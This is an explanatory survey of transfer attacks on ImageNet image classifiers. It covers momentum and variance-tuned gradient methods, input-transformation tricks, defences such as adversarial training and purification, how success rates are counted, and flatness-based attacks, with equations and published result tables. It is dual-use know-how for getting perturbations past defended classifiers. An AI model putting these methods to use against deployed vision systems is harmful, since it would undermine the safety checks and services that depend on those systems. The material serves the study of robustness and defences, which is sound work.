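# Variance tuning and feature-importance-aware perturbations in transfer attacks on defended image classifiers

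## What is a transfer attack, and what makes a classifier defended?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the alteration using a different classifier on their own machine, without access to the target classifier. They then submit the altered picture to the target, which often mislabels it too.

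Variance tuning and the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), both from 2021, make the alteration carry over more often, particularly to classifiers with some defence against attack. Both build on a small family of older attacks. How impressive their results look depends on the classifier's defence and on what counts as a success.

### The attacker's position

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed that they carry over from one network to another. The team searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it, and found one for every picture they tried. They then fed the altered pictures to other networks. On a set of handwritten digits, pictures built against one small network produced 20.3% errors on a second network with different layer sizes, while random noise of greater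 average size produced none. Pictures built against the second network produced only 6.6% errors on the first, so even in this early study the result depended on which network the attacker worked on.

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one network, the surrogate model, to fool another, the target model. The attacker knows everything about the surrogate, including its weights (the numbers set during training), but knows only the target's task. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, distinguishes transfer between models of the same kind, between different machine learning techniques, and between different tasks. The work on variance tuning and FIA belongs to the first and easiest case because the surrogate and target are both neural networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

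Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred transfer attacks and compare them with two other kinds of attack on an unseen model. Score-based attacks use the target's output scores, and decision-based attacks use only its labels. Both need to query the target repeatedly. A transfer attacker sends the target no queries, so it has no feedback to help it adjust the picture. The attacks considered here are also untargeted, which means they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. The attacker submits an ordinary image file, which can hold only whole-number pixel values, yet several studies tested pictures with fractional values. Wang and colleagues advise saving the pictures as image files before testing them.

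The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the attacker may change the picture. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A budget of 4/255 lets each number move up or down by at most 4 steps, or 1.6% of the range, and a budget of 16/255 allows 16 steps, or 6.3%. A red value of 120 could become anything from 116 to 124 under the smaller budget and from 104 to 136 under the larger. The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change all of them by the full amount. If $x$ is the original picture and $x^{adv}$ the altered one, the condition is $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. In papers, "ε = 16" means 16/255.

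In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across the whole image. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.001, and the budget is 4/255, the total grows by about 4.2. Random changes of the same size would nearly cancel, typically moving the total by about 0.008. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

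### From one step to momentum

The baseline attacks all use the loss, $J(x,y)$, which measures how badly the classifier does on picture $x$ with true label $y$. The loss is near zero when the classifier puts almost all its confidence in the right label, and large when it puts little there. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. The input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increased, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of it.

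The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this list once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Only the sign of each entry counts, so every number moves by the full budget. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each. With $x_t$ for the picture after $t$ steps (so that $x_0$ is the original and $x_T$ the finished $x^{adv}$) and $d_t$ for the input gradient at $x_t$, each step is

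$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(d_t)\big)$$

The Clip operation keeps each number within ε of its original value. A common setting is ten steps of 1.6 under a budget of 16. Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget, and matters more for defences than for transfer.

Taking more steps makes an attack more effective on the surrogate. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed perturbations on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, and tested them on that network and six others. Three of the six had undergone ensemble adversarial training, a defence explained below.

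| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Success on Inception-v3 itself | On three other undefended networks | On three ensemble adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 25.3–28.2% | 4.8–11.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 16.2–22.8% | 4.1–7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 35.6–48.8% | 7.8–15.2% |

I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate model it is computed on, but it does worse than single-step FGSM on other models. Wang and colleagues found this pattern again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's success rate was 99.6% on ResNet-50 and between 7.5% and 36.5% on seven other undefended networks, and FGSM did better on all seven.

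The usual explanation borrows from learning theory. Dong and colleagues wrote that I-FGSM "overfits" the surrogate because it greedily follows the local gradient into a poor local maximum of the loss, which is specific to that network's weights and which other networks may not share. FGSM "underfits" because it assumes that the loss rises linearly up to the edge of the budget, which is often false, and it fails even on the surrogate more than a quarter of the time. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) made the analogy with training explicit. They treated the image as the parameters being trained, the surrogate as the training data, and unseen targets as the test data. Transfer is then a form of generalisation, so methods that help a trained model generalise may also help a perturbation transfer.

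This is an analogy, and the success rates alone do not prove it. But it has been fertile, and the last row of the table fits it. MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative method of Dong and colleagues, also reaches 100% on the surrogate, so perfect success there does not by itself ruin transfer. What differs is the route. MI-FGSM keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

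$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The total starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It puts each step's gradient on the same scale, because raw gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. At $\mu=0$ the method is I-FGSM again, and at the usual setting of $\mu=1$ all past gradients count equally. For example, suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +3, +2, −1, +2 over four steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves that value up, up, down, up. With $\mu=1$, the running total is 3, 5, 4, 6, so MI-FGSM moves the value up at every step, even the third, where the gradient is negative.

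NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, changes where the attacker measures the gradient. It first jumps ahead in the direction of the running total and measures there:

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t$$

The remaining steps are the same as in MI-FGSM, except that $d_t$ is now the gradient at $x_t^{nes}$ instead of at $x_t$. The method is named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, whose method for speeding up optimisation looks ahead in the same way. It raises success on undefended targets but makes little difference on defended ones. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) ran attacks from Inception-v3 and found that replacing MI-FGSM with NI-FGSM raised success on the related network Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%. On the three ensemble adversarially trained networks, success changed by less than half a percentage point in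 either direction.

Variance tuning corrects the gradient that enters this running total. FIA keeps the momentum loop but replaces the loss with one computed on the network's intermediate features.

### Altering the picture before taking the gradient

A second group of methods keeps the same loop but changes the image used to compute the gradient. The diverse input method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image, usually with probability one half at each step. The translation-invariant method (TIM) is designed to produce a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for each copy would be slow, so TIM computes one gradient and blurs it with a small kernel, which gives nearly the same result.

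The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages gradients over copies of the picture with all pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The copies get darker but stay the same size. To justify SIM, Lin and colleagues measured the loss of four networks on pictures with rescaled pixel values and found it nearly flat for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy, at one sixteenth, falls just outside that range. Admix, a later related method, blends in a small portion of a picture from another category. The composite transformation method (CTM) combines DIM, TIM and SIM, and Wang and He treated it as the strongest transfer attack available when they wrote.

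Lin and colleagues call these tricks a form of "model augmentation". A network that receives a resized or darkened picture behaves like a slightly different network with about the same loss, so the attacker can simulate many surrogates with only one. An attacker with more resources can use several real surrogates. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' raw output scores before computing the loss, and found that this worked better than averaging their probabilities or their losses. Many of the highest success rates in this literature come from such ensembles and are not comparable with single-surrogate figures.

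### What a defence does to the perturbation

A classifier can be defended in several quite different ways. Some defences change the classifier's weights through training and leave the input image unchanged. Others clean or scramble the image before it reaches the classifier.

Adversarial training, the main method of the first kind, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they transferred examples computed on the original, undefended network to the adversarially trained one, the error rate was 19.6%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, which indicates that the direction of the perturbations matters.

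Single-step training has a weakness, though. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which studied the method on ImageNet, reported that an adversarially trained network may classify single-step examples more easily than clean images, because it can learn the regularities of the attack. Dong and colleagues attribute the weakness to the network generating its own training perturbations, which lets it learn to generate harmless ones.

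Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which breaks that coupling by using perturbations from other networks with fixed weights as well as from the network being trained. Nothing removes the perturbation at test time, but the network has learned to respond less to the kind that other networks produce, which is what a transfer attacker sends. The protection depends on how closely the attack resembles the training examples, and Dong and colleagues soon reported that momentum attacks crafted on several surrogates could get through. The three networks in the last column of the table became the standard "defended" targets of the following years.

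PGD adversarial training, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, makes the network face a strong attack on itself at every stage of learning. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The aim is to keep the loss low for every perturbation within the budget, whichever network the perturbation comes from. The method requires several extra passes through the network for each training step and usually reduces accuracy on clean images. In 2019 Lin and colleagues still described it as difficult to scale to large datasets, which helps explain why researchers studying transfer attacks so often tested against the ensemble-trained networks.

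The second sort of defence works on the picture:

- **Denoising.** The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a separate network that tries to subtract the perturbation. Its training compares the classifier's internal features for the clean and the denoised picture, since a small error in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers.
- **Random resizing and padding.** The defender changes the picture's size and position at random, so that a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions no longer lines up. DIM is the same operation in the attacker's hands, and Cihang Xie was first author of both papers. An attacker who uses DIM has in effect rehearsed against this defence.
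- **JPEG compression and bit reduction.** Compression discards fine detail, and with it part of the perturbation. Bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With 8 levels in place of 256, neighbouring levels lie about 36 steps apart. A shift of 4 steps then disappears roughly nine times in ten, while a shift of 16 crosses into the next level about 44% of the time, and where it does cross, the rounding enlarges it.
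- **Purification.** The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a network that learns to restore perturbed pictures. DiffPure adds random noise to drown the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise and rebuild a plausible clean picture.

In randomised smoothing, which fits neither sort of defence neatly, the defender classifies many copies of the picture, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common label. A perturbation succeeds only if it changes which label is most common. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that the label cannot change, but only for perturbations up to a certain overall length.

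These defences are also used together. Wang and He tested against nine advanced defences, and in five of them, including JPEG, bit reduction and NRP, the classifier behind the filter was an ensemble adversarially trained Inception-v3. So a success rate against "JPEG" in their tests reflects both the filter and the adversarial training.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who build defences usually measure robust accuracy, which assumes an attacker who knows much more about the model than a transfer attacker does. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the model as hard as they can and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. AutoAttack, a standard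 test for this purpose, combines several attacks, most of which use the target's own gradients. It needs no manual tuning, so a defence can't appear robust just because someone tuned the attack poorly.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by robust accuracy and collects the models in its Model Zoo. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, in case AutoAttack overestimates that defence's robustness. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is 4/255. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses nine of RobustBench's ImageNet models, with robust accuracy from about 25% to just under 60%.

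This measure also applies to transfer attacks. If a model truly withstands every perturbation within the budget on an image, no transfer attack within that budget can succeed on that image, because the surrogate's perturbation is one of those the model withstands. This reasoning doesn't extend to larger budgets, so a score at 4/255 does not establish robustness at 16/255.

### Two ways to count a success

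Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attacked pictures that the target labels wrongly, $f(x^{adv}) \ne y$. Djilani and colleagues count a picture only if the attack changes the target's answer, $f(x^{adv}) \ne f(x)$. They chose this measure to separate robustness from differences in the models' accuracy before any attack. The two definitions agree for a target that makes no mistakes on clean pictures, but they can give very different rates for a defended target.

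Take 1,000 pictures and a target with a clean error of 38%, which means that it mislabels 380 of them before anyone attacks. An "attack" that returns every picture unchanged scores 38% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Now let a weak attack flip 20 of the 620 correct answers and alter no others. It scores 40% under the first definition and 2% under the second. As a share of the pictures that the target originally got right, the damage is 3.2%. (The floor of 38% is approximate, since a perturbation can by luck turn a wrong answer into a right one.)

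Many papers avoid most of the problem by choosing images that the models already classify correctly. Wang and He used 1,000 that nearly all their test models classified correctly, so clean error should account for little of their measured attack success. It seems to account for much more with the adversarially trained target in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score within a point of 40% against that target, and no untargeted attack in the benchmark scores below 38.4% against it. I-FGSM scores only 7.5% against an undefended vision transformer in the same test. It is unlikely to be five times more effective against a model trained to resist attacks, so most of the 40% was probably clean error.

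## How does variance tuning change the attack's gradient?

Variance tuning corrects each gradient before MI-FGSM adds it to the running total. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM use only gradients from the image's path during the attack, and Wang and He suspected that this makes it easy to end up at a maximum specific to the surrogate. In March 2021, they proposed also measuring gradients at random points around the path.

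### The correction, step by step

For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, the correction is

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\|x'-x\|_\infty < \beta\epsilon}\big[\nabla_{x'} J(x',y)\big] - \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

The first term is the average gradient over all pictures $x'$ within a distance $\beta\epsilon$ of $x$. The second is the gradient at $x$ itself. Nobody can average over infinitely many pictures, so the attacker takes a sample of $N$ neighbours:

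$$V(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla J(x+r_i,\,y) - \nabla J(x,y)$$

Each $r_i$ is random noise with entries drawn uniformly from $-\beta\epsilon$ to $\beta\epsilon$. Wang and He used $N=20$ and $\beta=1.5$. With a budget of $\epsilon=16$, the noise moves each pixel value by up to 24 steps, which can take a neighbour outside the budget. This does no harm, because the attacker uses the neighbours only to measure gradients and never submits them.

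VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuned version of MI-FGSM, repeats four operations:

1. Compute the raw gradient $d_t$ at the current picture $x_t$.
2. Add $v_t$, the correction from the previous picture, and put the scaled sum into the running total: $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \dfrac{d_t+v_t}{\|d_t+v_t\|_1}$.
3. Sample $N$ neighbours of $x_t$ and compute $v_{t+1}=V(x_t)$ for use in the next step.
4. Move the picture: $x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$.

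The correction starts at zero, so the first step is the same as in MI-FGSM. Each step needs 21 gradients, compared with one in MI-FGSM. VNI-FGSM makes the same change to NI-FGSM, with $d_t$ measured at the look-ahead point. Setting $\beta$ to zero makes every neighbour identical to the picture, so the correction disappears and the original attacks remain.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the undefended Inception-v4 by 28 percentage points, to 71.7%, and NI-FGSM's by 25 points, to 76.5%. Both attacks had much lower success rates on the three ensemble adversarially trained networks, and variance tuning more than doubled them.

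### A difference of gradients, one step old

What Wang and He call the "gradient variance", $V(x)$, is the neighbours' average gradient minus the gradient at $x$. It has one entry for each pixel value, and each entry can be positive or negative. A statistical variance is an average squared distance from the mean, so it measures spread and can't be negative. $V(x)$ doesn't measure spread, because it is zero whenever the neighbours' gradients average to the gradient at $x$, however much they differ from each other.

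If the attacker added the correction to the gradient at the same picture, the raw gradient would cancel:

$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_t+r_i)$$

The result is exactly the neighbourhood average. VMI-FGSM comes close to this, but its correction is one step old, so it also includes the change in the raw gradient since the last step:

$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_{t-1}+r_i) + \big[\nabla J(x_t)-\nabla J(x_{t-1})\big]$$

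The delay saves no computation, because the attacker samples the neighbours of $x_t$ during step $t$ anyway and could use them in that same step. Wang and He did not report testing this simpler version.

They took their inspiration from variance reduction in stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Training estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time, and these estimates are noisy. The stochastic variance reduced gradient method (SVRG), by Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang, occasionally computes the average gradient over all $n$ training examples at a saved set of weights $\tilde w$. For a randomly chosen example $i$ with loss $f_i$, it then uses

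$$\nabla f_i(w) - \nabla f_i(\tilde w) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f_j(\tilde w)$$

Like the previous equation, this one takes a current gradient, subtracts an older one, and adds an average at the older point. SVRG's correction averages to zero over the random choice of $i$, so it removes noise without changing the expected direction. In a transfer attack, the gradient of a fixed surrogate at a fixed picture has no randomness to remove, so the correction instead changes the direction from the slope of the loss to roughly the slope of a smoothed loss.

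Wang and He acknowledged some differences between their method and SVRG. SVRG is meant to speed up training and averages over training examples, while their method is meant to improve transfer and averages over nearby images. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) follows SVRG more literally. It treats several surrogate models as the training examples and uses an inner loop of updates to reduce the differences between their gradients.

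### A worked example with one pixel value

Suppose that a picture has a single pixel value $x$, between 0 and 1, and that the surrogate's loss is

$$J(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

The first term has a constant slope of 1, which the surrogate shares with other networks. The second is a small ripple specific to this surrogate. An attacker who wants the change to transfer should increase $x$. The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, but it dominates the gradient, $1+5\cos(50x)$, which swings between −4 and 6.

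At the point where $50x=\pi$, the raw gradient is −4. It has the wrong sign, so I-FGSM would decrease $x$. Averaging the gradient over a radius $r$ on either side gives

$$1 + 5\cos(50x)\,\frac{\sin(50r)}{50r}$$

With Wang and He's radius of 1.5 × 16/255, or about 0.094, the final fraction is −0.21. The average gradient is therefore about +2.06, which has the right sign.

VMI-FGSM uses the correction from the previous picture. If that picture was one step of 1.6/255 away, its raw gradient is −3.76 and the average is +2.01, so the correction is +5.77. Adding this to the current gradient of −4 gives about +1.77, which still has the right sign.

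The delay does little harm at this point because the gradient is at its lowest and changes slowly nearby, but it matters more elsewhere. Over a full ripple, the raw gradient has the wrong sign at 44% of positions, the tuned gradient at about a third, and the fresh neighbourhood average at 11%. These percentages don't carry over to real pictures, because those have hundreds of thousands of pixel values and ripples of many lengths, and momentum smooths out some of the errors. They do show that the benefit comes from the averaging and that only experiments can justify the delay.

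### An earlier attack that averaged gradients

Three years before variance tuning, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the raw gradient with a neighbourhood average, taken over 20 copies of the picture, each with Gaussian noise added. They argued that a network's gradient is very noisy from one picture to the next, even when the network classifies well. The loss should have a similar broad shape in two accurate networks, but the local noise in one should be largely irrelevant to the other.

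They tested this explanation by measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The surrogate's averaged gradient was more similar to the target's raw gradient than the surrogate's raw gradient was, and the similarity increased steadily with more samples. They also split the gradient of one surrogate, ResNet-34, into the averaged direction and a remainder. In their plot, a small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small change in the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change in the remaining direction did not. The averaged direction corresponds to the shared slope in the example above, and the remainder corresponds to the private ripple.

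The averaging improved transfer. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, success on ResNet-152 rose from 50.1% with the plain attack to 80.6% with averaging. Both attacks computed 100 gradients per picture, the plain attack in 100 steps and the averaging attack in five steps of 20 samples each. The plain attack may have overfitted over so many steps, but averaging also beat momentum when every attack took five steps. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, momentum alone succeeded on 65.6% of pictures, averaging alone on 73.1%, and the two together on 86.5%.

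That combination is almost VMI-FGSM. The noise is also similar in size, with a standard deviation of about 14 steps in VMI-FGSM (uniform noise of up to 24 steps) and 15 in Wu and colleagues' attack. Wang and He added the one-step delay and the version with Nesterov's look-ahead. They did not cite the 2018 attack or compare theirs with it, so their results do not show whether the delayed correction is better than plain averaging.

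Averaging gradients helps an attack transfer only if the surrogate's loss and the target's share a broad slope. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Wu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 using LeNet, an old network with 76.9% accuracy, as the surrogate. Averaging raised the success rate only from 30.8% to 31.7%. Between ResNet-20 and a DenseNet, both more than 92% accurate, it raised the success rate from 85.9% to 97.6%. LeNet's loss probably had a different broad shape, so smoothing it did not bring it closer to the target's.

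### How many neighbours, and how far away

Wang and He varied both settings with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and no input transformations. The success rate rose sharply as $N$ went from 0 to 20 and only slowly after that. This is expected, because the error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size. In the one-pixel example, the average of 20 random neighbours typically differs from the true value of 2.06 by about 0.75, which is seldom enough to change the sign. Using 80 neighbours would halve the error but take four times as much computation.

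The radius matters more. Even $\beta=0.2$ clearly improved on MI-FGSM. A radius that small would leave the average at −3.7 in the one-pixel example, so the improvement suggests that real surrogates also have ripples much finer than the example's. Success peaked at $\beta=1.5$ on undefended networks but was still rising at that value on the ensemble adversarially trained networks, and Wang and He chose 1.5 as a compromise.

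*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with a related attack. Success on undefended networks peaked at a radius of three times the budget, while success on adversarially trained ones kept rising. Beyond 4.5 times the budget, success fell on all of them. Wu and colleagues argued that too little noise fails to smooth the loss, while too much replaces the gradient at the picture with an average over pictures that no longer resemble it, which would explain the eventual decline. They also found that the best amount of noise depends on the surrogate, and was about 15 steps for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

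It is less clear why a wider radius works better against defended networks. Adversarial training may have made them insensitive to fine patterns, so that only the broadest slopes of the surrogate still apply to them, but none of these papers tested that idea. Wang and He found the best radius by measuring success on their target networks. A real transfer attacker gets no feedback from the target and so cannot tune the radius this way.

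### Later attacks choose their sample points differently

Several later attacks keep the momentum loop and the averaging but measure the gradients at different points. At each step, EMI-FGSM (enhanced momentum) averages the gradients at several points, usually 11, spaced along the direction of the previous gradient rather than spread in all directions. In tests by Ge and colleagues with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, EMI-FGSM beat VMI-FGSM on the undefended Inception-v4, by 80.7% to 74.8%, but VMI-FGSM did better on all three ensemble adversarially trained networks.

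The gradient relevance attack (GRA) mixes the raw gradient with the neighbourhood average. It gives the average more weight when the two point in different directions, where the raw gradient is least reliable. In the one-pixel example at $50x=\pi$, the two have opposite signs, so GRA would rely on the average.

PGN (penalizing gradient norm), which Ge and colleagues introduced, looks for places where the loss is high and the gradient is small. For each random neighbour $x'$, it computes the gradient $g'$, takes a small step downhill to a second point $x^*$, and computes the gradient $g^*$ there. It then averages the following quantity over 20 neighbours:

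$$(1-\delta)\,g' + \delta\,g^*, \qquad \delta = 0.5$$

The two gradients approximate a second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes and is slow to compute. When Ge and colleagues added the exact penalty to I-FGSM, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2%, but the time for 1,000 pictures rose from 52 seconds to 470. The two-gradient version reached 37.9% in 96 seconds. In practice, PGN is also an average of gradients at nearby pictures, with half of the sample points shifted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

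Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, took the shift further. They called their attack NCS, and a later version of the paper uses the name MEF, for maximin expected flatness. It aims for a region where the average loss is high and the losses vary little:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{x_i'} \; \big[E(J) - \lambda\,\sigma(J)\big]$$

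Here $E(J)$ and $\sigma(J)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss over the sampled neighbours $x_i'$, so this attack does use a statistical measure of spread. The inner minimum moves each random neighbour to a nearby point where the objective is low. Finding that point exactly would require computing extra gradients, so the attack estimates the direction to it from gradients computed in earlier steps.

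Qiu and colleagues showed that PGN and reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) are special cases of their attack under certain conditions. RAP, by Zeyu Qin and colleagues, looks for the neighbour with the lowest loss and raises the loss there. The common framework makes the attacks easier to compare, but the spread term has little effect at the settings Qiu and colleagues used. They set $\lambda$ to about 0.0006, which changes the weight on each neighbour's gradient by around 0.1%. Nearly all the difference from plain averaging must therefore come from the choice of sample points.

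### Do flat regions of the loss transfer better?

The PGN, NCS and RAP papers all attribute their results to flatness. A flat maximum is a region where the loss is high and changes little between similar pictures. The idea comes from training, where many researchers believe that networks generalise better if small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. For attacks, the argument is that another network's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced. An altered picture on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss could therefore miss the other network's peak, while one on a broad plateau would still be on the plateau.

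The attacker needs a region where the loss is high as well as flat, because a flat region of low loss is useless for the attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes achieving both as a significant challenge.

Ge and colleagues offered the most direct experimental support for a link between flatness and transfer. They added a penalty on the size of the gradient at a random nearby point to two existing attacks, which raised the average success rate on seven unseen networks by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. They also plotted the loss around images made by different attacks and found wider flat regions around those made by their own attack, PGN. However, they acknowledged that there was still no theory connecting flatness to transfer.

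This evidence doesn't establish that flatness itself improves transfer, because a gradient penalty also changes the path the image takes, and a better path could improve transfer whether or not it ends somewhere flat. In the one-pixel example, every neighbourhood of radius 24/255 contains the full range of slopes from −4 to 6, so no point is flatter than any other by Ge and colleagues' measure, the steepest slope nearby. Averaging still finds the right direction there, so the success of neighbourhood averaging is not, on its own, evidence that flatness helps.

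### What a bound on transfer implies

In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged the belief that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They split the loss on the target into two parts: the loss on the surrogate, and the difference $D$ between the target's loss and the surrogate's. An altered picture transfers well if the first is high and the second is small. For a perturbation $\delta$, they proved that

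$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\|D(x+\delta)\|^2 \;\le\;& \mathbb{E}\big[\|D(x)\|^2 + C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big] \\ &+ (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla \log F(x+\delta)\|^2\big] \\ &+ 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i \big|\partial_i^2 \log F(x+\delta)\big|\Big]\end{aligned}$$

$F$ is the surrogate's output, $\partial_i^2$ is the second derivative with respect to the $i$th pixel value, and $C$ is a constant no greater than 1 that depends on how pictures are distributed. The first line measures how much the two networks differ on unaltered pictures, which the attack cannot change. The second measures the slope of the surrogate's loss at the altered picture and corresponds to flatness. The third measures curvature, or how quickly the slope changes.

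The loss can have a small slope at an image and still have high curvature there. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero both at $x=0$ and at its first peak, where $x^2=\pi/2$, but its second derivative is 2 at $x=0$ and about 6.3 in magnitude at the peak. An attack that minimised only the slope would treat these two points as equally good.

The result shows that a small slope does not guarantee good transfer. Flatness may still matter, since a smaller slope lowers the bound if the other terms stay the same. A picture with a higher bound will not necessarily transfer worse, because the true difference may lie far below the bound. The proof also assumes that $\|\delta\|^2$ is small. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 16/255 on every value of a 299 by 299 picture has a squared length of about 1,056, so the bound may not be very informative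 about the attacks in these experiments.

Fan and colleagues used their theory to design TPA, an attack that penalises the gradient at random points around the altered picture. Small gradients throughout a neighbourhood imply low curvature as well as a small slope. PGN already samples neighbours out to three times the budget, although Fan and colleagues describe earlier attacks as penalising the gradient only at the altered picture itself. TPA beat the attacks they compared it with, including VMI-FGSM and RAP, but they did not include PGN, the closest existing method. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether reducing curvature gives TPA an advantage over PGN.

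Other theoretical work also gives flatness a partial role. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound in which flatness helps but the discrepancy between surrogate and target also matters. Its attack addresses the discrepancy as well by extending RAP to a diverse set of surrogates. Fan and colleagues call their bound the first of its kind, but *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) credits Yang and colleagues with an earlier one from 2021, based on the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients. Wu and colleagues' LeNet result fits all three accounts, in which smoothing the surrogate's loss does little good when the two networks differ too much.

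### When a flat region is deceptive

In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (November 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that two measures of flatness can each mislead. RAP tries to reduce zeroth-order flatness, the largest change in the loss within a neighbourhood, while PGN targets first-order flatness, the largest gradient within it. They argue that RAP can settle in a poor local region if the search radius is too small, and that PGN can be misled by "deceptive flatness", a small level area surrounded by steep changes in the loss.

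Their attack, AFA (adversarial flatness attack), combines the two measures and computes four gradients for each neighbour. It did better than PGN on every undefended network they tested. Their ablation, which removed the new parts of the attack one at a time, is more informative about why. Removing all of them leaves MI-FGSM with plain averaging over random neighbours. The success rates below are for attacks that use Inception-v3 as the surrogate. ViT-B/16 and PiT-S are vision transformers, whose design differs greatly from Inception-v3's.

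| Attack | Gradients per neighbour | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | PiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM with plain averaging | 1 | 79.9% | 75.5% | 46.0% | 44.3% |
| NCS | 1 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| PGN | 2 | 85.6% | 81.6% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| AFA | 4 | 89.9% | 87.7% | 56.7% | 59.2% |

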